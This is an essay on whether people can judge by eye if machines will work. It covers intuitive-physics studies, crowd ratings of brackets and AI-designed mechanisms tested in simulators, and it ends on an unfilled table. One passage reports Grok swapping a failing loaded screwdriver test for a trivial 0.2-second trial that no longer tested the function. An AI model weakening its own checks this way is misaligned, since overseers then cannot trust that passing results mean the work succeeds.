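# Human Intuition as a Proxy for a Machine's Measured Performance

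## How well people can foresee what a machine will do

Intuitive physics is the everyday, untaught understanding of how objects balance, fall, roll and collide. People rely on it when they judge by looking whether a machine will work. Psychologists have compared this understanding with physical fact for several decades, mostly using simpler objects such as wheels and stacks of blocks, and a few engineering researchers have asked people to rate actual components. People do better than chance on some of these tasks, but on others they err in the same direction, including those with training. The pattern of errors matters more to a designer than the average accuracy, because it determines which properties of a machine can be reflected in its apparent plausibility (how likely it seems to work, to someone who inspects it without testing it).

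### Wheels, bicycles and zippers

A rolling wheel is about the simplest machine part that defeats intuition. When a cylinder rolls down a ramp without slipping, its acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/(mr²)),

where g is the acceleration of free fall, θ the angle of the ramp, m the cylinder's mass, r its radius and I its moment of inertia, which grows as the mass lies further from the axis. For a solid cylinder I equals half of mr², and the acceleration comes to two thirds of g sin θ. For a thin hollow one I equals the whole of mr², and the acceleration comes to one half. So the solid cylinder gains speed a third faster than a hollow one of the same mass and radius, and making either of them heavier or bigger changes nothing. The quantities a viewer can most easily compare cancel out, and the one that counts is a ratio nobody sees. A demonstrator who lets a thin axle do the rolling, while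 end pieces hang over the sides of the ramp, can make one object accelerate more than 25 times as fast as another.

Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, ran five experiments on how people judge wheels. Undergraduates made large errors both when they reasoned through problems and when they watched the motion. Bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers showed similar misunderstandings, despite their experience with wheels or mechanics. People also misjudge the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. The point traces a row of arches that meet in sharp points at the ground, but people draw loops at the bottom. *The Curtate Cycloid Illusion* reports that animating the wheel did not eliminate this error, though people with high spatial ability made it less often.

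Familiarity with a whole machine helps less than one would think. For *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson gave 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. Lawson counted only mistakes that would stop the bicycle from working properly. A frame that joins the two wheels makes steering impossible, and a chain looped round both wheels would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. Forty-four per cent made at least one such mistake. Poor drawing skills don't explain this, since 40 per cent also made a mistake when picking the correct arrangement from four pictures. Lawson told a second group, of 94, to think about how a bicycle works before they drew, and 60 per cent of them still made a mistake. Most of the rise is explained by that group's larger share of women, who did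 worse than men throughout. Among 68 cycling enthusiasts, 9 per cent made a mistake.

Another 58 non-experts drew a bicycle with a real one in front of them, and only 16 per cent made errors. This matters for judging designs because an engineer inspecting a machine can see it, whereas much of what Lawson measured was a failure to remember an arrangement visible on the object. But people can copy the position of a chain without understanding what it does. The picture task is closer to inspection, and in that task two in five people accepted a wrongly built bicycle.

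People also overrate their understanding of devices, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil found it in 2002. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

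Rozenblit and Keil suspected, as Lawson recounts, that the illusion of understanding is stronger for mechanisms because people who can see the parts may mistake seeing them for understanding them. If so, a machine with visible parts will inspire more unearned confidence than one in a sealed box. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds another possible cause: people may believe they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon exposes the illusion even for unrelated ones. These findings concern confidence, though, and people who overestimate their understanding can still predict correctly. For example, a person who can't explain how a zipper works may still know when one is about to jam.

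### Will it fall?

Judging stability is a fairer test of intuition, since people have stacked and knocked over objects since infancy. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks, and asked them to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the tower would fall. Participants judged each tower six times, and after each answer they saw a physics simulation of what happened to it under gravity. Sorted into "falls" and "stands", their answers matched the simulation 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Their average ratings correlated with the true outcomes at 0.64. They did not improve over the six rounds despite the feedback, and ten new participants who received no feedback gave nearly the same ratings.

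Battaglia and colleagues then built a model of how people might arrive at such answers. It treats the mind as running a rough physics simulator several times over, each time from a slightly different guess at where the blocks are:

judgement ≈ (1/K) Σ f(S(x + εₖ, φₖ)), summed over runs k = 1 to K.

Here x stands for the true positions of the blocks, εₖ for a random error in seeing them, φₖ for a small random push such as a breeze or a bump, S for the simulator, and f for the proportion of blocks that fall in that run. The model matched people best with a position error of a fifth of a block's shorter side and a push about as strong as a light tap. With those settings, its output had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, far higher than the exact simulation's.

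One tower in the set stood, but nearly every slightly shifted copy of it would have collapsed. People and the noisy model both rated it among the least stable, which was wrong by the test. But if someone built it by hand, with each block slightly out of place, it would probably fall. People seem to judge whether towers *like* this one stand, which is closer to robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions, parts or starting positions vary) than to the outcome of a single exact trial. A simulation can therefore be right that one perfect copy of a design works, while an observer who dislikes the look of it is right that the design isn't robust.

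The 66 per cent figure comes from hard cases. Battaglia and colleagues point out that everyday arrangements are more often clearly stable or clearly unstable, and that people should do better on them. Other figures in this literature may be too high. *When it all falls down*, a study of how such judgements relate to spatial ability, used only towers on which pilot observers had agreed with the simulator more than 55 per cent of the time. This was a reasonable way to avoid marking sensible judgements under uncertainty as errors, but accuracy on towers chosen this way does not show how often people are right about a tower picked at random.

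Memory can also distort judgments of stability. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, showed 100 people towers of six blocks for one second each and asked them to rebuild each tower on screen, without mentioning stability. Of the 56 towers that would have fallen, 36 were rebuilt as more stable than the original and 9 as less stable. A second experiment, with another 100 people, used four blocks, which are easier to hold in short-term memory. Of 32 unstable towers, 18 were rebuilt as more stable and one as less stable. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Part of the effect may be a drift towards the typical tower from both sides, since 46 of the 144 stable towers in the first experiment were rebuilt as less stable. Still, a designer who compares a new sketch with the memory of an unstable earlier one may remember the earlier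 design as sounder than it was.

### Two accounts of where the errors fall

Psychologists explain these results in two main ways, and the explanations differ over what kind of machine will fool an observer.

On the older account, people use rules of thumb. Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, argued that a person judging a moving object can make effective use of only one salient dimension of information. People judge adequately when only one quantity matters, such as the path of the object's centre of mass. When the outcome depends on several quantities combined, they rely on just one of them. Wheels cause this difficulty because their mass distribution matters as well as the motion of their centre. The account predicts systematic errors that novices and experts share and that instruction barely reduces. The physics teachers fit that prediction, and Proffitt and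 Kaiser (1991), in *Observer properties for understanding dynamical displays*, concluded that formal training has little effect on people's common-sense grasp of simple mechanical systems. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, found that animation can evoke accurate intuitions. On the one-dimension account, it should do so where only one quantity matters, which would explain why it leaves people as confused as before about wheels.

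The rival account, from Battaglia and colleagues, is that people run rough mental simulations. If so, their errors should cluster where small differences in the starting position change the outcome, and a long chain of collisions should be harder to foresee than a short one because the uncertainty grows at each step. This account also allows people to consider several quantities at once. In later experiments of the same study, Battaglia and colleagues varied the masses of the blocks as well as their arrangement, and people's predictions shifted as the model predicted, which a strict one-dimension rule has trouble explaining.

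The theory that people predict physical events by simulating them mentally has trouble explaining one logical error. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, showed 60 people clips of about 0.7 seconds in which a ball dropped towards a hole in a lawn while a cannonball flew across the scene. On one showing they asked how likely the ball was to end up on the grass, and on another how likely the cannonball was to hit the ball *and* the ball then to end up on the grass. The second outcome cannot be likelier, since it requires the first, but people gave it an average of 44.7 per cent, against 37.4 for the first. The effect recurred in an experiment with 180 people and varied wording, and in another with 100 people and different scenes. Someone who counted outcomes over a set of complete simulations could not make this mistake, because every run in which both things happen is also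 a run in which the ball lands on the grass. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) gives two more failures as evidence against simulation. People lose track of which object is which, and they often predict physical events in the wrong order.

Defenders of simulation have amended their account in response. According to *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. Someone asked only about the ball may leave out the cannonball and simulate the ball dropping into the hole. When the question mentions the cannonball, people include it in the simulation, which gives the ball a way to reach the grass. A model built on this idea fits the conjunction error well.

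The amendment brings the two accounts closer together, since an observer who uses a rule of thumb ignores some quantities and one who runs a partial simulation ignores some objects. Researchers now write both accounts as programs and test them on the same trials. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), for example, compares a model that has an intuitive-physics level with a version that lacks it, on problems about a person moving blocks. It also compares the model with preregistered rules of thumb, one of which picks the goal that leaves the blocks the shortest distance to travel.

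The two accounts have much the same implications for a machine such as a catapult. An observer should be a fair judge of whether the frame will tip over when the arm swings, because that depends on balance, much of which is visible. The same observer should be poor at judging how far the machine will throw, because the range depends on the combined effect of the two lengths of the arm, the counterweight and the angle of release, and a small error in any of them changes it.

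Whether averaging many people's predictions improves accuracy depends on why individuals make errors. If the errors come from independent noise in how each person sees and mentally simulates the machine, they cancel and the average should be good. If everyone relies on the same misleading cue, the average of a thousand predictions will be as wrong as a single one.

### Rating the strength of brackets

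In *When Crowdsourcing Fails* (2015), Burnap, Ren and colleagues asked 181 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate the strength of eight load-bearing brackets from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong). The brackets differed in shape but used the same amount of material. Raters saw all eight together for at least 20 seconds, then rated them one at a time in random order. For the true scores, the researchers simulated how far each bracket deformed under the same load and scaled the results from 1 to 5, so "strength" here means stiffness. They also stretched each person's ratings to fill the scale, which removed differences between lenient and harsh raters.

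The plain average of all the ratings had a mean squared error of 1.001, which means it was typically off by about one point on a five-point scale. Rating every bracket a 3 would give a mean squared error of 1.71 if the true scores were evenly spaced, so the crowd's ratings contained some information about the true scores, but not much.

Averaging failed because the raters' errors were not independent. A rater's score for a bracket can be modeled as the sum of the true value, a bias that raters share, and that rater's own random error. Averaging over 181 people divides the typical size of the random error by the square root of 181, or about 13, but leaves the shared bias unchanged, so adding more raters with the same bias would not have helped.

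Burnap and colleagues expected unskilled raters to be a problem, so they built a Bayesian network that estimates the designs' true scores and each rater's skill at the same time, from the ratings alone. The model assumes that people who know little guess, so their ratings scatter, while experts' ratings cluster around the truth. It therefore gives more weight to raters who consistently agree with others. In simulated crowds of 60 that fit this assumption, the model identified the experts once the crowd contained enough of them, and the error fell to almost nothing. On the real crowd, its error was 1.728, which was worse than the plain average's.

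To see why, the researchers grouped the raters by how similar their eight ratings were, and found five clusters. One was skilled, with an error of 0.544. The other four were just as internally consistent but wrong, with errors of 1.415, 1.652, 2.203 and 6.031. Each of these four had apparently settled on an idea of what makes a bracket strong and applied it consistently, as the rules-of-thumb account predicts, although nobody asked the raters for their reasons. The model gave weight to the wrong people because it treated consistency as a sign of skill.

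The researchers could identify the skilled raters only because they had already computed the answers. They could not have told the good cluster from the bad ones by the ratings alone. Discarding the four wrong clusters increased the average's error to 1.228, because some of those clusters' errors had been cancelling other raters' errors in the opposite direction. Adding ten simulated experts, who always gave the true score, did help the model find the right group. Companies that have opened design to the public seem to have reached a similar view from experience. Burnap and colleagues mention that Fiat used its own engineers to filter the public's ideas for a concept car, the Mio, and that Local Motors gave heavy weight to its internal team when it developed the Rally Fighter.

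*Wisdom of Micro-Crowds in Evaluating Solutions to Esoteric Engineering Problems* (Ulu, Messersmith and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people with some training would do better as a group. The researchers recruited 15 mechanical engineering graduate students, whom they call practitioners, meaning people familiar with the field but not specialists in the problem at hand. The students rated the same eight brackets and three sets of 3D-printing cases. In the first set, they judged how much supporting material a printer would need for an object in six different orientations, and in the other two, how good the surface finish would be. Online crowds of 100 also rated the printing cases, and the researchers reused the earlier crowd's data for the brackets. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

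| Task | Online crowd, plain average | Practitioners, plain average | Practitioners, Bayesian model | Practitioners whom the model's estimate beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support material | 0.403 | 0.111 | 0.055 | 87% |
| Surface finish, simpler object | 0.438 | 0.202 | 0.113 | 87% |
| Surface finish, more complex object | 0.402 | 0.196 | 0.116 | 93% |
| Bracket strength | 0.339 | 0.197 | 0.173 | 93% |

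The method that had failed on the online crowd now gave better results than the plain average on all four tasks. Among people with a common grounding in mechanics, consistent raters do tend to be right, so a model that rewards consistency also rewards accuracy. Small groups were enough, since when the researchers drew random groups of 5 to 14 from the 15 students on the support-material task, the larger groups outranked their own members only slightly more often than the smaller ones did.

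The comparison on brackets calls for some caution because Burnap and colleagues' own average error converts to 0.25 on this scale, not 0.339. The difference is presumably due to their stretching each person's ratings before averaging. The practitioners are still ahead, but by a smaller margin. On the same conversion, the skilled cluster hidden in the online crowd had an error of about 0.18, so fifteen students together judged brackets about as well as that cluster did. The students were still off by 0.7 of a point on the five-point scale. The printing tasks, on which they did best, ask for estimates of area and volume, which people can more or less see.

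### The aircraft that looks right

The best-known defence of the trained eye is the aviation adage "if it looks good it flies good." Nobody knows who coined it. Barry Popik, in *“If it looks good, it flies good” (aviation adage)*, traces the full saying in print to 1976, when the *Los Angeles Times* quoted a Concorde passenger who believed it dated from the Second World War. A 1968 classified advertisement offered a small second-hand aeroplane that "looks good & flies good", but the seller did not present its looks as evidence of how it flew.

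The belief that a good-looking aircraft will fly well rests on a respectable inductive argument. Aircraft that fly well share visible features, and people who have spent their lives around aircraft have learned to recognise those features, perhaps without being able to list them. A new aircraft is the same sort of machine as the old ones, so if it looks right to these people, it will probably fly well. Each of these steps can fail separately.

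Good designs plausibly share visible features when the machines face the same physical demands. Bluff shapes, for example, cause high drag on any machine moving through air at a given speed. When the demands change, those features stop being a guide. Neil Armstrong said in 1969 that the Apollo lunar module had to be the exception to the saying, "because it flew very well" and was probably the ugliest flying machine anyone had designed. It flew only in space, where streamlining does nothing. Differences that affect performance can also be hidden. A solid and a hollow cylinder can look the same from the side, but the solid one reliably rolls down a slope faster.

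Exposure does not seem to be enough to teach people which features determine performance. The brackets' shape was in plain view and determined the result, yet most of the online raters could not judge the result from it. A minority could, and people with an engineering education did better as a group. Lawson's cyclists also knew their machine. But bicycle racers and physics teachers did no better than students on problems about wheels, and participants who judged the same 60 towers six times with feedback did not improve. A racer can learn how a bicycle handles without ever finding out whether a heavier rim changes its acceleration down a slope, so a mistaken belief about the rim can go uncorrected. An aircraft designer who sees both the drawings and the flight-test reports for many projects is better placed to learn, at least about the properties that the reports measure.

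Judging a design by its resemblance to earlier ones is most likely to fail when the design is unfamiliar, which is also when expert judgement is most needed. Ulu and colleagues came close to testing this. They asked 15 practitioners to rate the usefulness, feasibility, novelty and quality of 114 conceptual designs for four unrelated problems, including a peanut sheller for places without electricity and a device to immobilise a joint. The designs had very little in common in structure or function. The practitioners' individual errors were large, and the Bayesian model had a larger error (0.327) than the plain average (0.239). Error was measured against the ratings of two trained experts, who agreed with each other only moderately about quality, so the result shows that practitioners differed from the experts but not who was closer to the truth. It also suggests that the advantage seen on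 brackets depended on having one kind of object and one clear criterion.

Another objection is that the saying lacks evidence even if all three premises are true. Successful shapes may come to look right only after they have succeeded. People see an aircraft win races or wars, they see its outline on posters and in imitations, and their taste adjusts. Someone who then surveys the history of aviation will find that the good aircraft are handsome, even if no one could have picked them out from the drawings. People also forget the handsome failures. The quotations that Popik collects cannot settle the matter, because the speakers are mostly describing aircraft that already had a record, and one speaker, a member of the Joint Strike Fighter's design team, was praising the team's own product.

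The objection is strong, and it can be tested by collecting ratings from drawings before the first flight and comparing them with the flight tests. The bracket and tower experiments took this approach, using shapes with no history that could have trained anyone's taste and outcomes that the researchers calculated. People could still predict performance to some extent by eye, more than the strongest version of the objection allows but much less than the saying implies. The saying may still be partly true of aircraft when designs change slowly, because taste formed by past successes then reflects what worked, and the next design is similar enough for that taste to apply.

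### When the eye is informative

People judge an outcome by eye most accurately when it depends mostly on one visible quantity, as the amount of support material under a printed object does but the acceleration of a wheel does not. A designer can often tell in advance whether a question is of this kind by listing what the result depends on. If several of those factors multiply or divide one another, even an expert's confident first impression deserves little weight.

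The outcome should also be clear by some margin, because people are good at recognising a tower that is clearly stable or clearly unstable and make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the two. When they call a machine precarious but it passes an exact simulation, a sensible next step is to shift the parts a little and run the simulation again, since they may have noticed a fragility that a single run cannot reveal.

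Judges need a verified record of predictions on similar machines. Agreement among them is not enough, as the four wrong clusters show. Burnap and colleagues suggest adding other information, such as raters' confidence, their behavior while rating, and the designs' features. A more direct method is to test a few of the designs, have everyone rate those along with the rest, and give more weight to the people who got the tested ones right. With eight brackets and errors as far apart as 0.544 and 6.031, testing two or three brackets would probably have exposed the worst of the clusters. It also helps to have each judge write out how the machine works before rating it, because participants in Rozenblit and Keil's study lowered their ratings of their own understanding after doing this.

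Ratings that consumers or pilots give a machine after using it are a different kind of evidence, because the raters have tried the machine. For judgements from appearance alone, how useful a given level of accuracy is depends on what the designer uses the judgements for. A correlation of 0.64 is useful for deciding which designs to test first, but much less useful for choosing a single winner from a large field without testing any.

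## Why machines that look right fail when tested

The towers and brackets in those experiments only had to stay still. Most machines have to move, pass force from one part to the next, and reset so they can repeat the cycle. A drawing shows one position, usually with no load, and the viewer has to imagine the rest. The viewer therefore judges the machine from a small part of what it will go through, and most of the faults described below occur in conditions the drawing doesn't show.

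The fullest record of such faults comes from machines that AI models designed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, gave four models 46 mechanisms to design in CAD (computer-aided design) software, a set of tasks called FunCADBench, and tested the results in a physics simulator. Nobody rated how convincing the designs looked, so the study doesn't show how many good-looking machines fail. But it records what went wrong in individual machines, often in enough detail to judge whether an observer could have noticed.

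### A test fitted to each design

The 46 mechanism families range from a hinged toolbox, a wall hook and a pair of scissors to an alarm clock, a three-digit combination lock, a machine that sorts and counts coins, and a music box with interchangeable tunes. For each family, the designer receives a written request that specifies what the machine must do but not how.

That freedom complicates testing, because one alarm clock may run on a falling weight and another on a mainspring, and a test that winds a spring won't work on the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a template for each family that lists the operations to perform, the quantities to measure and the conditions for a pass. The template stays the same for every design in the family. An AI agent other than the designer then applies it to each machine. The agent identifies the handle, decides where and how hard to push, and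 chooses which part's motion to record, but it is not allowed to alter the machine. The simulator runs the trial, and a program checks the measurements against the pass conditions.

In one trial of a windscreen wiper, a motor with a torque limit of 2 newton-metres turned the crank at 60 revolutions a minute. The arm had to sweep through 88 degrees at least three times, returning each time to within 1 degree of the same position, and no joint could open by more than 0.2 millimetres. The program also checked for overlapping parts ten times per simulated second. A design succeeds only if it passes every check, so a machine that does almost all of its job still fails.

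That wiper failed its first trial because the crank kept reversing. The designing agent attributed the failure to the motor's speed control and asked for a gentler setting and a trial one second longer. The same machine then passed. Designers may change such operating conditions as long as the required functions stay the same. A pass therefore means that the machine worked in a simulator under conditions its designer could influence, and a physical copy might still fail.

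### Parts that collide out of sight

Parts in a CAD model can overlap in ways that real parts cannot. The overlap is hard to see in a picture because the viewer sees a line where the surfaces meet, just as with two parts that fit properly. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, produced a bicycle whose steering assembly overlapped the fixed frame. Some of Lawson's volunteers also drew bicycles that could not steer, but an attentive viewer can catch their mistake by asking what happens when the rider turns. Astra's bicycle lacked the necessary clearance between parts, which is not visible from their general arrangement.

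The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 21 parts form 210, and nearly every pair has to avoid colliding throughout the motion. Two parts that are well apart at rest may collide after a quarter turn.

Language models have also been bad at finding overlaps from a written description. *Agentic Design of Compositional Machines* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2025) introduced BesiegeField, a simulated environment in which models build machines from standard blocks. The study gave eight models descriptions of faulty machines, including the size of every block and how it attached to its neighbours, and asked for all the pairs of blocks that overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 42 per cent of these pairs. No other model found more than 21 per cent, and Claude Opus 4 found 4 per cent. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

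### A part on the wrong axis

The recurring faults that Zhang and colleagues found in BesiegeField include missing supports, parts fixed to the wrong neighbour, and wheels on the wrong axis. A wheel rolls at right angles to its axle, so if the axle is out of line by an angle α, a machine moving at speed v drags the wheel sideways at v sin α. At 10 degrees this is 17 per cent of the machine's speed, and at 90 degrees the wheel does not roll at all.

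A part attached to the wrong component is harder to notice than an obvious error such as a wheel turned 90 degrees, because it may be in almost exactly the right place. A catapult's counterweight, for example, has to hang on the arm. If it is attached to the frame a few centimetres away, it makes the machine heavier without helping the throw.

Position can matter as much as direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro designed a catapult whose overall scheme was feasible, but it failed to throw its boulder because the container that held the boulder was in the wrong place. The researchers made a small change by hand to where the container sat, and the catapult worked. The container's place on the arm affects how fast the boulder travels and in which direction it leaves. On level ground a projectile lands at a distance of

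v² sin(2θ) / g,

where v is the speed at release and θ the angle above the horizontal. At 45 degrees the sine is 1, and at 85 degrees it is 0.17. A fast arm that lets go at the wrong moment sends the boulder almost straight up.

An observer who approved of the broken catapult would have been right that the idea was sound but wrong that the machine would work. A machine's appearance reveals a good deal about what kind of mechanism it is, but much less about whether its dimensions are correct. BesiegeField offers some evidence for this. When Zhang and colleagues gave other models the design plans that Gemini had written, the resulting machines looked more like catapults but still did not perform as well as Gemini's. People who built machines in the same game similarly reported that even when they understood a mechanism, they often could not predict how the position of the pivot or the payload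 would change the throw.

### A load that is not passed on

A ratchet screwdriver turns its bit on the forward stroke of the handle and must hold it still on the return. In a FunCADBench design by the model Grok 4.6, the bit advanced on both forward strokes and the handle returned correctly both times, but the bit slipped backwards, which would undo part of each turn. In most ratchets, a small catch called the pawl blocks reverse motion. An observer can see the pawl resting against a tooth but not how much force the pawl can withstand before slipping.

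In Grok's two-cylinder engine linkage, the motor drove the crank, but the crank kept reversing and neither piston completed a cycle. Grok concluded that the crank had too little rotational inertia to keep turning steadily, so it enlarged the flywheel, reduced the damping in the piston guides and shortened the base. The larger wheel then rubbed against a cylinder, so Grok moved the wheel outwards to leave about 5 millimetres of clearance. In the next formal trial, both pistons completed three cycles and the machine passed all eight functional checks. Because Grok changed several things at once, the repair does not prove its diagnosis. The wiper had also shown the same symptom, which its designer attributed to a different cause. If Grok was right, a viewer could have seen the flywheel without being able to tell that it was too light. The flywheel's weight would have mattered through its moment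 of inertia, which students, cyclists and physics teachers neglect when they judge a rolling wheel.

Loads on parts that do not move are hard to judge as well. When a force pushes on the free end of a bar with a rectangular cross-section, the greatest stress in the bar is

σ = 6FL / (bh²),

where F is the force, L the bar's length, b its width and h its thickness in the direction of the push. Since the thickness enters as a square, a bar that is 30 per cent thinner carries about twice the stress.

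*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents design single aluminium parts when they can only look at pictures of their work. Each part had to carry stated forces with a safety factor (the strength of the material divided by the highest stress in the part) between 2 and 5. The agents hit that range in 49 of 83 designs (59 per cent) when they used stress analysis to guide their revisions, but in only 6 of 27 (22 per cent) when they had just pictures. For each of the four models tested, at least half of the designs made from pictures alone were too strong. Few would have broken, so the agents mostly erred on the safe side and wasted material. In a machine, the extra material can also do harm, because a heavier arm is harder to accelerate.

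### Functions that work alone but not together

Astra designed its alarm clock in a version of FunCADBench that gave the designer a simulator but let it choose its own tests. Astra ran the escapement, the device that lets a clock's wheels advance one tooth at a time, for ten simulated minutes, and it advanced about ten turns. Astra tested the striker separately. It did not test setting the alarm, letting it go off and stopping it while the clock kept time, and it acknowledged this when it delivered the design. In the assembled clock, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. The separate tests were unlikely to reveal this fault because it lay between the timekeeping parts and the alarm parts.

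A person inspecting a complicated machine probably also checks one subsystem at a time. The amended simulation account holds that people mentally simulate only the parts they consider relevant. If so, someone asking whether the clock will keep time has no reason to think about the alarm lever, and could judge each subsystem correctly but fail to predict that the clock will jam.

### A first cycle that spoils the second

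One of the clearest failures in FunCADBench was a gripper designed by Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic. A central plunger pulls two jaws together through a pair of links, closing them on a block that rests between them. Before it failed, the gripper had passed Fable's own test of one round of closing, holding and releasing.

The formal trial lasts eight seconds and has two rounds. The plunger closes the jaws, and between one and three seconds a force of 5 newtons pulls outward on the block along the jaw faces. The jaws must grip with at least 10 newtons and let the block slip no more than 1 millimetre. They then open, and at four seconds the plunger closes them again for a second round with the same load, but the block is not returned to its starting position first.

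Fable's gripper held the block the first time. When the jaws opened, the block tipped off its rest, so the second grasp closed on empty space and registered 0 newtons instead of the required 10.

In response, Fable widened the contact pads from 12 to 20 millimetres in each direction, widened the rest under the block, and lowered the limit on the plunger's force from 50 to 35 newtons. During the revision, an overlap check flagged a flat stop, which Fable replaced with three small buttons. In the new trial, the block stayed within reach of the jaws, the second grasp reached 14.40 newtons under the same 5-newton load, and the gripper passed all 16 functional checks and the overlap check.

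The trial does not show which of the three changes stopped the tipping. One change was to operate the machine with a gentler pull, so the redesigned gripper might still fail with the old pull. Two successful rounds also don't establish that the gripper would work on the hundredth. But the original failure is a useful example of what an image leaves out, because a picture of the first grasp would have shown a gripper holding a block, and a picture of a working gripper would look the same.

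Grok's door latch had a related fault. The handle drew the latch back and the door opened and closed, but the latch came to rest on the edge of the strike plate (the metal plate on the door frame) instead of entering its opening. From across a room, a door closed this way looks the same as a locked one. The design passed 13 of its 15 functional checks and failed the two on re-locking. Grok reshaped the sloping face of the latch and added a shoulder to catch the strike plate, and the design then passed all 15 checks. Grok then cut away some material where the latch still overlapped the plate on the door's edge.

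### What testing added

To find out how much the tests contributed, Zhang and colleagues had Astra and Grok design all 46 machines under five conditions. Each model had one attempt of up to three hours at each machine. The researchers then used the same separate evaluation for every condition to determine which designs worked.

| What the designing agent had | Astra, machines that passed | Grok, machines that passed |
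|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Full test procedure, but only pass/fail results | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Full test procedure, but no images | 20 of 46 | 18 of 46 |
| Full test procedure | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

The first row comes closest to the situation of a designer who has to rely on judgement, although the agents could write their own tests. Its results probably make the designs look worse than they were. In the first two conditions, another agent had to build a working physical model of the finished design before testing it, and a design counted as unsuccessful if the model was never finished. One of Astra's machines was shown to work, but some of the 45 counted as unsuccessful may never have been tested.

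A simulator helped, but Astra gained more from tests that covered everything the machine had to do. Agents with a simulator did not always use it to test the right thing. When Grok's test of another ratchet screwdriver failed numerically, Grok replaced a two-stroke, 1.4-second trial under load with a 0.2-second trial in which the bit barely moved. The new trial ran without errors but did not test whether the screwdriver drove anything. Grok labelled it a basic check and did not claim that the design worked, but the process no longer included the important test.

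Knowing how a design failed is also much more useful than knowing only that it failed. With only pass/fail results, Grok's total fell from 19 to 8 and Astra's from 22 to 0. Astra scored zero partly because it gave up early. It handed over unfinished work in 43 of the 46 runs, typically with more than two of its three hours left, and often wrote that it lacked the evidence to choose a next step. Grok kept working until time ran out in 36 runs.

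Taking images away from the designing agent made little difference. Astra's total fell by two and Grok's by one, differences small enough to be chance when each machine gets a single attempt. The set of tasks Astra solved changed more than its total did. It solved 16 tasks in both conditions, six only with images, and four only without, including the gripper. The result shows that a designer with good measurements can do nearly as well without ever seeing the machine. It does not show that looking is useless to a human engineer, because the agents could query the exact geometry of their designs as numbers and seldom looked at images even when they were allowed to.

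Even with the full procedure, the models left many machines unfinished. Fable did best, solving 32 of 46 tasks, while Kimi K3 solved 14. Each of the four models solved eight or nine of the 11 low-complexity tasks. Of the 15 high-complexity tasks, Fable solved five, Astra one, and the other two none. When the researchers weighted the tasks by what they required, all four models did worst on contact, which covers parts that engage, release, lock or rub.

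### Twenty connections

One reason for the drop on complex machines is arithmetic. Suppose that a machine has 20 connections, that it needs every one of them, and that each is right with probability 0.95. If the connections are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

An observer who checks the connections one at a time will find little to worry about in any of them, but the machine is more likely to fail than to work. For the machine to work with probability 0.9, each connection would need to be right with probability 0.995.

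People are unlikely to do this multiplication by eye. In a study by Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, participants judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Someone who made the same mistake about a machine might become more confident with every part that looks sound, even though each additional part that has to work lowers the odds that the whole machine will.

Connections are independent if learning that one is right or wrong doesn't change the chances for the others. In real designs, faults can occur together. A designer who has misunderstood which way an axis points may get every joint of that kind wrong, and if all 20 connections were always either right or wrong together, the machine would work with probability 0.95. Faults can also exclude one another, as when two parts compete for the same gap and more room for one means less for the other. If no two faults ever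 occurred in the same machine, the 20 chances of 0.05 would add up to 1, and every machine would have exactly one fault. A 0.95 chance per connection is therefore compatible with any chance of success from 0 to 0.95. The calculation also assumes that the machine has no spare parts that could take over from a failed one.

FunCADBench allows a rough check on how far chance explains repeated failures. Zhang and colleagues had Grok attempt every task eight times with no access to its earlier attempts. It passed 129 of the 368 runs, or 35 per cent. If every run had independently had that chance of success, Grok would have been expected to solve 44 or 45 of the 46 tasks at least once. It solved 24, including seven that it solved every time, and never solved the other 22.

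Some of this gap must reflect differences in complexity, since a machine with 100 connections like those in the example would work only 0.6 per cent of the time. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed at a simple machine. The hinged toolbox has the lowest possible rating on all five of the benchmark's scales of mechanical demand, yet all four models failed it in the main experiment, and Grok passed it in only two of its eight later attempts. Errors that a designer tends to repeat are like the bias that the bracket raters shared, in that more attempts of the same kind do little to remove them. Information from tests helps more, and Grok solved 36 tasks in up to eight tries when it could read the records of its previous attempts.

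### Revising a design without testing it

A designer without a simulator can still inspect a design and change whatever seems wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this in BesiegeField. A model first produced up to eight machines, some of which were valid, meaning that the simulator could load them without their parts conflicting. An inspecting agent then criticised each valid machine from a written description, without seeing a picture or running the machine, and another agent revised it. The table gives the mean throwing distance for catapults and the mean distance travelled for vehicles, with the number of valid machines behind each mean in brackets.

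| Model (2025) | Throwing, first design | Throwing, after untested revision | Movement, first design | Movement, after untested revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
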